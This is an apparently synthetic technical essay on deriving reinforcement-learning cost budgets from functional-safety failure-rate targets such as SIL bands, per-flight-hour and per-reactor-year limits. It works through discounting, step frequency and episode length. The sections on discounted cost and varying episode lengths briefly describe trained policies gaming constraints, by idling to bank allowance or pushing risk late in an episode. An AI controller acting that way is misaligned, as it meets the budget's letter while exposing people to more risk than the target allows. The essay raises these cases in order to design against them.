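# Converting functional-safety failure-rate targets into per-episode cost budgets for reinforcement learning

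## Failure-rate targets and cost budgets: what each number means

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to keep people from harm, such as a valve that opens before a pressure vessel bursts or a barrier that comes down before a train arrives. Engineers set numerical limits on how often such equipment may fail dangerously. Depending on the industry, they state the limit per hour of operation, per occasion on which the equipment has to act, per flight hour or per reactor-year. We call all of these limits "failure-rate targets".

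Reinforcement learning produces a control policy by trial and error. A program tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, and shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end state or a time limit. To limit what goes wrong during an episode, researchers add a second signal, called a cost, and set an upper limit, called the cost budget, on the expected total cost of an episode.

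A failure-rate target and a cost budget both look like limits on bad events. An engineer who wants a learned controller (a policy produced by training) to run a machine may already have a failure-rate target from a safety assessment and need a cost budget for training. Whether the budget can be derived from the target depends on what each one counts and what it averages over.

### Hazards, dangerous failures and risk

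Most of the engineering vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010) defines harm as injury, ill health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, depending on who or what is exposed and whether people can escape.

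The wording of these definitions determines which events are counted. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, describes an Airbus A340 that overran the runway at Quito in 2007 and was scrapped. American aviation rules class that as an accident. The first edition of IEC 61508 did not class it as a hazardous event, because nobody was harmed and property damage counted only if it led to injury. The 2010 definition includes property damage in its own right, so the same landing would now count.

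Functional safety is also limited to hazards that arise from how a system functions. In another of Ladkin's examples, it covers whether the barriers at a level crossing come down when a train approaches. Lead in the barriers' paint may also poison someone, but the standard does not cover it because it has nothing to do with how the crossing functions.

Many failures are harmless. A car engine that cuts out on starting is a nuisance, but a wheel that comes off at speed and brakes that do nothing when the driver presses the pedal are dangerous failures. Whether a fault is dangerous can depend on its surroundings. *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, gives the example of a valve that fails to close, which is dangerous if a safety system relies on closing that valve and otherwise does not matter.

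The standard's numbers apply to safety functions, which are specified actions that prevent a specified hazardous event or reduce its consequences. In an IEC overview of the standard (2022), for example, a valve must open within 2 seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. A demand is an occasion on which the function has to act, such as this rise in pressure. In normal operation, a separate control system keeps the plant in a safe state, according to *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Demands on a low-demand function arise when that control system fails.

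Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. IEC's overview gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about once in 10 years without protection. A safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 reduces the frequency to about once in 800 years, but the severity is still one death. An airbag instead makes collisions less severe without changing how many occur. Ladkin remarks that an airbag therefore fits the standard's definition of a safety function badly, and suggests treating it as an honorary one.

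He also finds the definition of risk too loose to calculate with. A regular cyclist is certain to get scratched eventually and has a small chance of being killed by a car, but the definition gives no rule for pairing those probabilities with those severities. Engineers solve this by fixing the consequence first and then limiting how often it may happen. A failure-rate target is therefore only a frequency or probability, since severity was already considered when the target was chosen.

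The choice rests on "tolerable risk", which IEC defines by what society currently accepts. Ladkin criticises this definition too. When he wrote, over 5,000 people a year died on German roads and drivers kept driving, so by the standard's logic German roads were safe. Still, every target depends on some judgement of what risk is tolerable, and the figure alone doesn't show that judgement.

### PFDavg, PFH and the four safety integrity levels

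The standard grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Each level has a permitted band for each of two failure measures. PFDavg is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour; the abbreviation comes from an earlier edition that called it a probability. The certification company Intertek (2026) reproduces both sets of bands. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from the industry group The 61508 Association, adds the matching risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by PFDavg.

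| Level | PFDavg (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH, per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The PFDavg and PFH bands include their lower ends and exclude their upper ones.

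The standard uses two measures because safety functions differ in how often they are needed. A low-demand function may sit idle for years, as Intertek notes, so it is measured by the probability that it fails when a demand arrives. If it fails silently, the failure has no effect until there is a demand, and stays hidden until then unless a test reveals it. A continuous-mode function is always operating. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives examples that include burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire control of an aircraft's flight surfaces. Such a function keeps the equipment in its safe state, and a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes. Because the function is in effect under demand all the time, a probability per demand makes little sense, and the standard counts its failures per hour.

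High-demand functions, like low-demand ones, act only on demand. A function is high-demand if demands come more than once a year, and low-demand otherwise. According to NTNU, IEC 61508 puts high-demand functions in the PFH column because, after a dangerous failure, a demand will probably come before anyone can bring the equipment to a safe state.

The consultancy Kenexis, in its podcast, calls the once-a-year line technically wrong and would classify functions by how often operators test them. This is reasonable, because testing helps only if it finds a silent failure before the next demand occurs. That depends on how the test interval compares with the interval between demands, not on a fixed period of one year.

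To get the frequency of hazardous events from a PFDavg, an engineer multiplies it by the demand rate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* describes the reverse calculation, in which the demand rate and the tolerable hazard rate determine the PFDavg that a function needs. In high-demand or continuous mode, the dangerous failure rate is already the hazard rate. The two columns nearly agree at the boundary between the modes, which is one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ demands per hour. At that rate, a PFDavg of 10⁻⁴, the upper limit for SIL 4, gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ hazardous events per hour, very close to the SIL 4 upper limit of 10⁻⁸ for PFH.

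NTNU's notes give the example of a fire pump, where the demand is a fire and the pump must run until it is out. The pump has a 2% chance of failing to start. Once running, it fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, and a fire takes three hours on average to put out, which adds another 3% chance of failure. With a total of 5% and one fire every 20 years, the pump fails during a fire about once in 400 years, or 2.5 × 10⁻³ times a year (the notes misprint the exponent).

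Despite its name, PFDavg does not come from watching how a function responds to demands. The underlying quantity, PFD(t), is the probability that the safety system is unable to do its job at time t, whether or not a demand arrives then. NTNU averages it over the interval τ between two proof tests, which are scheduled checks that bring hidden failures to light:

PFDavg = (1/τ) × the integral of PFD(t) from t = 0 to t = τ

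If hidden failures arise at a small constant rate, PFD(t) rises almost linearly after each test, and its average is about half the failure rate times the test interval. The 61508 Association works through the full calculation for a pressure-protection function with three pressure transmitters, a logic unit and two valves, either of which can do the job alone. Each valve assembly develops undetected dangerous failures at a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so with yearly tests a single valve would contribute about 9 × 10⁻³. Two valves together contribute 1.05 × 10⁻³, mostly because the calculation assumes that 10% of failures disable both. The total for the whole function is 1.29 × 10⁻³, which is inside the SIL 2 band. Allowing for tests that miss some failures, and for more common-cause failures, raises the total for the same hardware to 3.39 × 10⁻³.

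Such a sum describes random hardware failure, which results from parts degrading. Faults in specification, software or design are systematic failures, which IEC 61508 handles mainly through requirements on how people develop the system. This difference matters greatly when the component is trained software. The sum also describes a complete function, from sensor to valve, so the limit applies to the combined result rather than to each component's failure rate. The standard's first edition already applied the target measures to "a safety function, allocated to" a safety-related system.

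The table stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because the IEC regarded these as the best that relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics, could achieve at the time. The IEC allowed that simpler designs might do better.

Other industries set limits for larger systems. Civil aviation guidance for large aeroplanes calls for an average probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less for a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one expected to destroy the aircraft and kill many people. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year as a benchmark for its nuclear power plant safety goals. The aviation figure is numerically equal to the lower end of SIL 4, but it counts a different event.

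### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a task in which one decision follows another. At each time step t the environment is in a state sₜ and the policy π picks an action aₜ. The next state depends, with some randomness, on those two alone. Each step also yields a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The constrained version, or CMDP, adds a cost function c(sₜ, aₜ) and a budget d. For an episode of N steps, the problem is to find the policy that will

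maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

with both sums running from t = 0 to t = N − 1. N is the horizon. E stands for the expectation under π, which is an average over starting states, over the randomness of the environment and over any randomness in the policy itself. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the weight of later steps; at γ = 1 every step counts in full. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the version in which the sums run on for ever. They also allow several cost functions at once, each with a budget of its own.

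Whoever sets up the task chooses c. It can mark entry into an unsafe state, measure damage or track energy use, and the mathematics is the same in each case, so cost need not correspond to harm in the sense of IEC 61508. Discounting can also make the total cost a poor measure of harm. With γ = 0.99, a collision that costs 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, though it does as much harm as a collision at step 1.

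Training often enforces the budget with the Lagrangian method, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe at length. The method replaces the reward by r − λc, where λ is a multiplier that never goes below zero. After each round, the training program compares the policy's expected cost with d and raises λ if the cost is over budget or lowers it if the cost is under, in proportion to the gap. As a result, training does not make cost as small as it could be. Wherever accepting more cost would increase reward, the best policy uses the whole budget. A safety engineer would be pleased to beat a failure-rate target by a factor of ten, but in a CMDP that margin usually means the policy earns less reward than the budget allows.

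### What an expected cost of 0.1 means

Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends in a forbidden zone, with γ = 1, and its policy has an expected cost of 0.1 per episode. Over 1,000 episodes, the robot will spend about 100 steps in the zone. Those steps could be spread across 100 episodes, one step in each, or they could all fall in a single episode in which the robot gets stuck. The expected cost does not limit the cost of any single episode, which can be as high as N.

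Because cost is counted in whole steps, an expected cost of 0.1 per episode limits the probability of at least one forbidden step in an episode to at most 0.1, by Markov's inequality, and the probability of 100 or more to at most 0.001. But it doesn't determine how often the robot enters the zone. Both patterns have the same expected cost, although the robot enters in one episode out of 10 in the first and one out of 1,000 in the second.

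The ambiguity disappears if the robot incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters the zone and no cost after that. The expected cost is then the probability that the robot enters the zone during an episode. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this form, with cost 1 on entering a failure state, as "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. It is the CMDP formulation closest to a failure-rate target, which makes it the natural starting point for any conversion.

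Even so, a budget permits behaviour that failure-rate targets are not meant to cover. Suppose a short cut through the zone saves the robot time, while the way round incurs no cost. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy takes the short cut at random in one episode out of ten. This is ordinary CMDP theory; according to the survey, an optimal policy may have to randomise to meet its constraints exactly. A protection system designed to skip one demand in ten would satisfy the same arithmetic, but an assessor would be very unlikely to pass it.

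Researchers also write the limit in other ways. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits on the expected total cost, on the expected cost per step, on the probability that the total exceeds some threshold, and on the cost at every individual step. For the robot, a threshold of zero would cap the chance of entering the forbidden zone, and a limit of zero at every step would forbid entry outright. The limit can also apply to a risk measure such as conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the worst share of episodes. Over the worst 1% of episodes, the corner-clipping policy averages 1 forbidden step and the policy that gets stuck averages 10, so this measure separates two policies that expected total cost does not. Kushwaha and colleagues still use expected total cost, the usual meaning of "budget", for most of their survey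 because it covers many practical cases and has the best-developed theory.

### The two kinds of number compared

The most visible difference is the unit. An hour has a fixed length, but the task's designer decides how long an episode lasts, so any conversion has to begin with the duration of a step and the number of steps. That conversion is arithmetic, but it is harder to account for the different populations being averaged. PFDavg and PFH describe equipment over its working life, including its actual wear and tests, while an expected cost describes the episodes that an environment produces. If the environment starts the robot near the forbidden zone more often than happens in the warehouse, the same policy will have a different expected cost.

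The numbers also apply to different things. A SIL applies to one safety function, and the core-damage figure applies to a whole plant. A cost budget applies to a policy and the environment in which it is measured. That environment may or may not include a protection function, such as a separate monitor that stops the robot, and the budget d does not indicate whether it does.

| Number | Event counted | Unit of exposure | Population averaged over | Object the limit applies to |
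|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFDavg | The function is unable to act | One demand | Time between proof tests, for equipment of that type | One safety function |
| PFH | Dangerous failure of the function | One hour | Operating hours, for equipment of that type | One safety function |
| Aviation target | A catastrophic failure condition | One flight hour | Flights of average length for the aircraft type | Each such failure condition, judged by its effect on the whole aircraft |
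| Core-damage frequency | Damage to the reactor core | One reactor-year | The initiating events and plant states in the risk model | The whole plant |
| Cost budget d | Whatever c assigns a cost to, added up over the steps | One episode | Starting states, environment randomness and the policy's own randomness | A policy in a given environment |

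## The case for converting the target directly

A failure-rate target can be converted directly into a cost budget if one unit of cost stands for one dangerous failure. A failure rate is an expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and a cost budget is an expected amount of cost per episode, so under this definition both count expected failures. The engineer then multiplies the target rate by the amount of exposure in an episode to get the budget.

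This argument doesn't require failures to be independent, because expected counts add up either way. Suppose a robot runs 180 episodes an hour, each with an expected 10⁻⁹ failures. The robot then has an expected 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, even if its failures come in clusters. PFH is an average frequency, so clustering doesn't affect it either. The conversion also doesn't need to account for severity at this stage, because the engineer fixed the consequence before setting the target.

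The conversion would also give designers a risk limit to use when training controllers. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes some threshold. A designer could give explosions a large negative reward, but would not know how likely one still was after training. Geibel and Wysotzki instead let the user set the highest acceptable probability and look for the policy that earns the most reward within that limit. A failure-rate target is an obvious source for that probability.

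### When expected cost is a failure probability

Their proof that such a limit fits the CMDP framework takes only a few lines. They call the dangerous states "error states", and an episode ends when the controller reaches one. An episode that ends this way has a total cost of 1, and any other episode has a total cost of 0. Since the total cost C can take only these two values,

E[C] = 1 × P(C = 1) + 0 × P(C = 0) = P(failure)

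Geibel and Wysotzki add a state after the end of the episode and charge the cost of failure on the transition into it. Each failure then costs exactly 1, even when the episode starts in an error state. This holds only if failure ends the episode and the cost is undiscounted (γ = 1). The reward can have its own discount factor.

Kushwaha and colleagues treat budgets this way for many kinds of failure, including a spacecraft crashing while docking, a legged robot falling over, a power grid blacking out and a patient dying in intensive care. In each case the designer caps the probability of failure at δ, which becomes the budget. For the spacecraft, they describe δ only as "a small acceptable risk level". A failure-rate target would provide a specific value for δ and a justification for it.

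Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, require a minimum probability that an episode is safe, meaning that its total cost is zero, and add a minimum confidence that the policy reaches that probability. In their two test problems, the required probabilities are 0.85 and 0.9, and the required confidence is 0.98. They calculate the confidence by Bayesian model checking, which starts by treating all values of the policy's true probability of a safe episode as equally likely. After s safe and v unsafe episodes, the estimate of that probability is a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, and the confidence is the share of the distribution above the required value.

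In the first problem, an agent has to stay close to a randomly moving particle while limiting collisions with it. The share of safe episodes settled just above the required 85%. This is expected, because constrained training trades any safety beyond the requirement for more reward.

None of these works takes its threshold from a functional-safety standard, and a limited search found no paper that derives a cost budget from a SIL band. Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, but they work in the opposite direction, from a trained policy to a SIL. They trained a robot arm to grasp a cube, with penalties for collisions and excessive speed. On the real arm, the policy averaged 742 steps per violation. They use the reciprocal, about 0.0013, as the probability of failure on demand. They assigned SIL 2 because this value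 lies in the SIL 2 band and on the basis of a safety expert's assessment.

A policy that moves an arm all the time is in continuous operation, so it belongs in the PFH column and its steps are not demands. Even if each step lasted a minute, 742 steps would take only about 12 hours. That gives 0.08 violations per hour, well above the SIL 1 upper limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the violations are non-hazardous, as Abbas and colleagues hold, they are not dangerous failures and neither column applies to them.

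### From an hour to an episode and a step

Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour and an episode lasts T hours. (Whether a learned controller has anything like a constant failure rate is a separate question, since its failures are systematic.) Divide the episode into n short slices. The probability of failure in each slice is about λT/n, so the probability of getting through all of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT). The probability of at least one failure in the episode is therefore

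P(failure) = 1 − exp(−λT) ≈ λT

The approximation λT exceeds the exact probability by about (λT)²/2. At λT = 0.1 the exact probability is 0.095, so the error is already small, and it is negligible at the smaller values that safety targets produce.

An episode of N steps, each of duration Δt, lasts T = NΔt. This gives the budget and the average probability of failure per step:

d = λNΔt

h = λΔt

This example uses the SIL 3 ceiling of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is 100 FIT (failures per billion hours). *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives SIL ceilings in FIT. The example assumes for now that the learned controller may use the entire allowance.

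The controller makes 50 decisions a second, so an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds, or 1/180 of an hour. The target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour then gives a budget of 10⁻⁷ / 180, or about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per episode and 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ per step. On average, the controller may fail in one episode out of 1.8 billion.

Checking such a figure to 98% confidence with Belzner and Wirsing's method would take about 7 billion episodes, or roughly 4,500 years of operation, even if none of them failed. Their own checks stopped after at most 1,000 episodes.

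Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, reach the same per-step figure by another route. They consider a learned component that answers requests, such as a program that estimates the distance to an object. If L is the PFH limit and D is the number of requests per hour, the probability P of an acceptable answer has to satisfy

P > 1 − L/D

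A controller running at 50 Hz handles 180,000 requests an hour, so with L = 10⁻⁷, L/D is again 5.6 × 10⁻¹³. For SIL 3, Morikawa and Matsubara take a required value of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ from a technical specification for safety-related sensors. At the same L, this corresponds to four requests an hour. Using the sensor figure for a 50 Hz controller would allow 45,000 times the permitted risk.

Other hourly targets convert in the same way. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour gives 5.6 × 10⁻¹² for a 20-second episode. A core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year must first be divided by 8,760 hours, which gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per episode. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) rounds the year to 10⁴ hours, which would make the budget about 12% stricter. That difference is small compared with other possible errors, but an engineer should still check whether a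 target refers to calendar time or operating time.

Targets per demand need an extra quantity, the expected number of demands in an episode:

d = PFDavg × expected demands per episode

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes the low-demand figures as limits per use, so an episode's budget is the limit multiplied by the expected number of uses (demands) in that episode. Suppose a learned emergency-braking function has a PFDavg of 10⁻³ and faces one demand a year. A 20-second episode contains an expected 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ demands, which gives a budget of 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if the simulator starts every episode with an obstacle in the vehicle's path, each episode contains one demand and the budget is 10⁻³. The brakes are the same in both cases, so a budget is meaningful only once the designer has specified which episodes it averages over.

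| Target | Per hour | Per 20-second episode | Per step at 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFH of 10⁻⁷ (ceiling for SIL 3) | 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| PFDavg of 10⁻³, one demand a year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The formulas are simple to apply, but it is easy to get them wrong, mostly because of details of the training set-up that have no counterpart in a safety standard.

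### Changing the control frequency

The allowance of 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ per step is correct only at 50 Hz. If the team later raises the control frequency to 500 Hz without changing the per-step limit, a 20-second episode will have 10,000 steps, and the permitted probability of failure will rise to 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ per episode, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is one SIL worse than the target, which has not changed.

If the episode stays at 1,000 steps, it now lasts only 2 seconds, and an unchanged budget of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ again permits 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. The fix is to store the target as an hourly rate and have the training program calculate d and h from the current step duration.

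Policy frequencies differ between real projects. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot's policy at 50 Hz and a drone's policy at 100 Hz, both with 10-second episodes. Under a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, both would have a budget of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per episode, but the drone would have half the allowance per step. The simulated physics ran four times faster than the policies, at 200 Hz and 400 Hz, so a designer who wants to charge cost per step has to decide whether to count policy steps or physics steps.

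The same problem affects Abbas and colleagues' SIL calculation. If their arm made decisions ten times as often but otherwise moved exactly as before, it would run about 7,420 steps per violation. The supposed probability of failure on demand would fall to 0.00013, which is in the SIL 3 band, even though the arm would be no safer.

Because h is an average, steps need not have equal shares of the budget. A warehouse robot may take nearly all its risk in the few steps when it crosses an aisle. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a way to divide the budget during the episode. A runtime shield, a program that can replace the policy's actions, sets a threshold for each step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps. If the next action would exceed this threshold, the shield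 substitutes a safer one. It also tightens the threshold in dense or rapidly changing traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069.

Tomashevskiy's costs measure how close the car comes to other vehicles, and they build up during an episode. If the cost were a rare crash instead, the shield would have to compare the predicted probability of a crash with the threshold, but it would deduct nothing from the budget until a crash happened. Over 1,000 steps without a crash, the threshold would rise from a thousandth of the budget to the whole budget, and the thresholds would add up to about 7.5 times the budget. To prevent this, the rule would have to change so that the shield deducts the risk of each action when the car takes it, even if no crash follows.

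### Counting events and counting time

In Geibel and Wysotzki's model, failure ends the episode. If the robot instead continues and incurs a cost for every step in the forbidden zone, the budget limits how much time it spends there, whereas a failure-rate target limits how often it enters.

Using the converted target as a budget on time is still safe, because the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe this inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* as a way to replace a limit on probability with a limit on cumulative cost. However, the resulting limit can be much too strict. If the robot stays in the zone for 2 seconds each time, one entry adds 100 to the cumulative cost at 50 Hz. A budget of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ then permits only 5.6 × 10⁻¹² entries per episode, a hundredth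 of what the target allows.

Multiplying the budget by 100 would make up for this only if the length of a visit stayed the same. After further training, the robot may learn to cut across a corner of the zone in a single step. It could then enter 100 times as often as the target permits and remain within budget.

Assigning the cost only when the robot enters the zone solves the problem. Because c(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, the state needs an extra flag that records whether the robot was already inside. The expected cost is then the expected number of entries, including repeat entries, which is what a frequency limit covers.

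Assigning a cost to every unsafe step nevertheless gives the training program more to learn from. Mestres and colleagues found that a constraint with a single safe-or-unsafe result for the whole episode tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse. They used a per-step cost in their experiments and proved that it can still enforce a limit δ on the probability of failure. In the basic version, an unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/N and a safe step has a cost of −δ/N, where N is the number of steps. Training must keep the expected total cost at or below zero. Since the δ/N terms add up to δ over the episode, the expected number of unsafe steps can be at most δ, and by the inequality above, the probability of failure can be at most δ too. They describe the two constraints as "not equivalent", since a policy can meet the limit on probability and still fail the limit on unsafe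 steps.

The division by N matters because the risk of failure accumulates over an episode. If each of 1,000 steps has a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the episode's failure probability is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), which also rewrites probability limits as cumulative costs, warns that it is not enough for the average step to be safe with probability 1 − δ. The paper therefore adds a margin to the constraint, large enough to keep the whole run safe with the required probability.

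Belzner and Wirsing count every violating step during training because this gives a finer signal, but when they check a policy, they test only whether the episode's total cost is zero. This seems the better approach for a failure-rate target, because the final check and the target then concern the same event.

### Discounted cost

Many training programs discount cost as well as reward. With γ = 0.99, the weights of 1,000 steps add up to about 100:

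1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

In effect, the budget covers about 2 of the 20 seconds. If every step had a 1% chance of being the last, the episode would stop after 100 steps on average, and the discounted cost of a failure that ends the episode equals the probability that it happens before this stop. Some papers, such as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), state a tolerated failure probability δ for discounted tasks with no fixed end, so δ doesn't apply to a particular duration unless someone specifies one.

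*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives the usual correction. If h is the permitted frequency of dangerous actions per step, the discounted budget is

d = h(1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

In that paper's experiments, a frequency of 0.1 with γ = 0.99 gives a budget of 10. For the 20-second example, the discounted budget is 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹. An engineer who used the uncorrected budget of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ would allow about ten times too many failures if the failures were spread evenly over the episode.

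*Feasible Actor-Critic* states this assumption, but a trained policy need not satisfy it. A failure at the last of 1,000 steps has a weight of 0.000044, so training favours policies that take their risks late. For example, a delivery robot might be able either to slow down near the end of its route or to rush past people to finish on time. If all its risk fell on the last step, the corrected budget of 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ would permit a failure probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at that step, some 2,300 times the target.

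Mestres and colleagues prove a bound for exactly this worst case. If the constraint uses discounted cost with an allowance of δ/N per step, the true probability of failure is at most δκ, where

κ = (1 − γᴺ) / (N(1 − γ)γᴺ⁻¹)

For γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, κ is about 2,300. To guarantee the original limit, they divide the allowance per step by κ, which reduces the total discounted budget to δγᴺ⁻¹, or about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the example. This forces the policy to be extremely cautious early in the episode, when a failure counts against the budget at full weight.

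It is simpler to discount the reward but not the cost. Where this makes training difficult, discounting the cost with a γ closer to 1 removes most of the error in the limit. With γ = 0.9999 over the same 1,000 steps, κ is about 1.05, so the limit can be wrong by at most 5%. Mestres and colleagues preferred a discount factor below 1 and a smoother cost because the combination performed better in practice.

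The appropriate discount factor also depends on the control frequency. A γ of 0.99 covers about 100 steps, which last 2 seconds at 50 Hz but only 0.2 seconds at 500 Hz. To cover the same time at 500 Hz, the designer has to replace γ with its tenth root, about 0.999.

### Episodes of different lengths

A robot that stops when it reaches its goal will have some short episodes and some long ones. To get an hourly rate from them, divide the expected cost by the expected duration:

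λ = E[C] / E[T]

Over many episodes, the number of failures divided by the number of hours approaches this value. Calculating a rate for each episode and then averaging the rates is a mistake. Suppose half the episodes last 2 seconds and half last 38 seconds, which keeps the mean at 20 seconds. With 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per episode overall, the robot meets the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If all the failures occur in short episodes, the average of the separate rates is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times too high. If they all occur in long episodes, the average is 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a robot that fails at nearly twice the permitted rate could pass.

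The ratio of expected cost to expected duration also correctly handles episodes that end early because of a failure. For a constant failure rate λ and a planned length T, the expected cost is 1 − exp(−λT) and the expected duration is (1 − exp(−λT))/λ, so the ratio is exactly λ.

A CMDP can enforce this limit directly. The requirement that E[C] / E[T] be at most λ is the same as

E[C − λT] ≤ 0

The designer subtracts λΔt from the cost of every step and sets the budget to zero. The resulting cost is close to Mestres and colleagues', except that the allowance for each step depends on the step's duration instead of its share of a fixed number of steps.

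However, the robot can exploit this conversion because idle time also increases the number of failures it is allowed. If it waits in a safe corner for 20 seconds before each 20-second run, it doubles its hours and can fail twice as often per run. Ordinary machines such as valves also accumulate idle hours, but they don't control when they are idle. If risky runs bring enough extra reward, a learned policy may end up idling so that it can take more risk later. The designer should therefore count only time in which the hazard can arise, or add a separate limit per completed run.

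### Risk that arises in one phase

The formula d = λT also assumes that the target allows equal risk at every moment, which is wrong for a hazard that can occur only in one phase of operation. In civil aviation, analysts calculate the probability of a failure condition over a flight of average length and divide it by the flight's duration in hours. The result must not exceed the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

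Suppose a learned controller handles only the last 20 seconds of a landing. Direct conversion gives a budget of 5.6 × 10⁻¹². But if the average flight lasts two hours, the allowance for this failure condition is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. If the condition can arise only in those 20 seconds, the landing can use the whole allowance, so the correct budget is 360 times the directly converted one.

An engineer should therefore calculate the allowance for a whole flight first and then divide it among the phases:

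d for one phase = λ × average flight time × share given to that phase

The shares cannot add up to more than 1. If the same failure condition can also arise during take-off, for instance, landing cannot have the full 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Basing the budget on an average flight makes it grow with flight length. On an aircraft type whose flights average ten hours, the same 20-second landing could have a budget of 10⁻⁸, five times the budget on the two-hour type, although the landing is no easier and the people on board are no less exposed to a crash. Because the target is averaged over the whole flight, a controller with a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁹ may also fail at a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour during those 20 seconds and still meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

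## The case that failure rates do not describe learned behaviour

Every formula in the conversion assumes that a learned controller has a failure rate λ, as a valve does. Many safety engineers would object to this assumption. A valve fails because its parts wear out, but a trained policy has no such parts, so if it steers a robot into someone, the flaw was already there when training ended. On this view, the conversion applies a number meant for one kind of failure to another.

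### Wear and mistakes

The objection rests on the distinction in IEC 61508 between random hardware failures and systematic failures. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, explains that engineers quantify only random hardware failures because hardware fails at predictable rates, even though nobody can predict when a particular part will wear out. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists triggers that can turn a mistake in specification or design into a systematic failure, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and incomplete data from a sensor. Reeve argues that systematic failures "cannot be quantified" because these triggers are hard to predict.

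Ladkin describes an accident that shows the difference. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed fast on a very wet runway in Warsaw. Its digital logic allowed the reverse thrust and the ground spoilers, which press the aircraft's weight onto its wheels, to operate only when it registered weight on the wheels. Neither system worked for about 9 seconds after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The same logic would have caused the same delay in any landing with the same sensor readings, even if no part had worn out.

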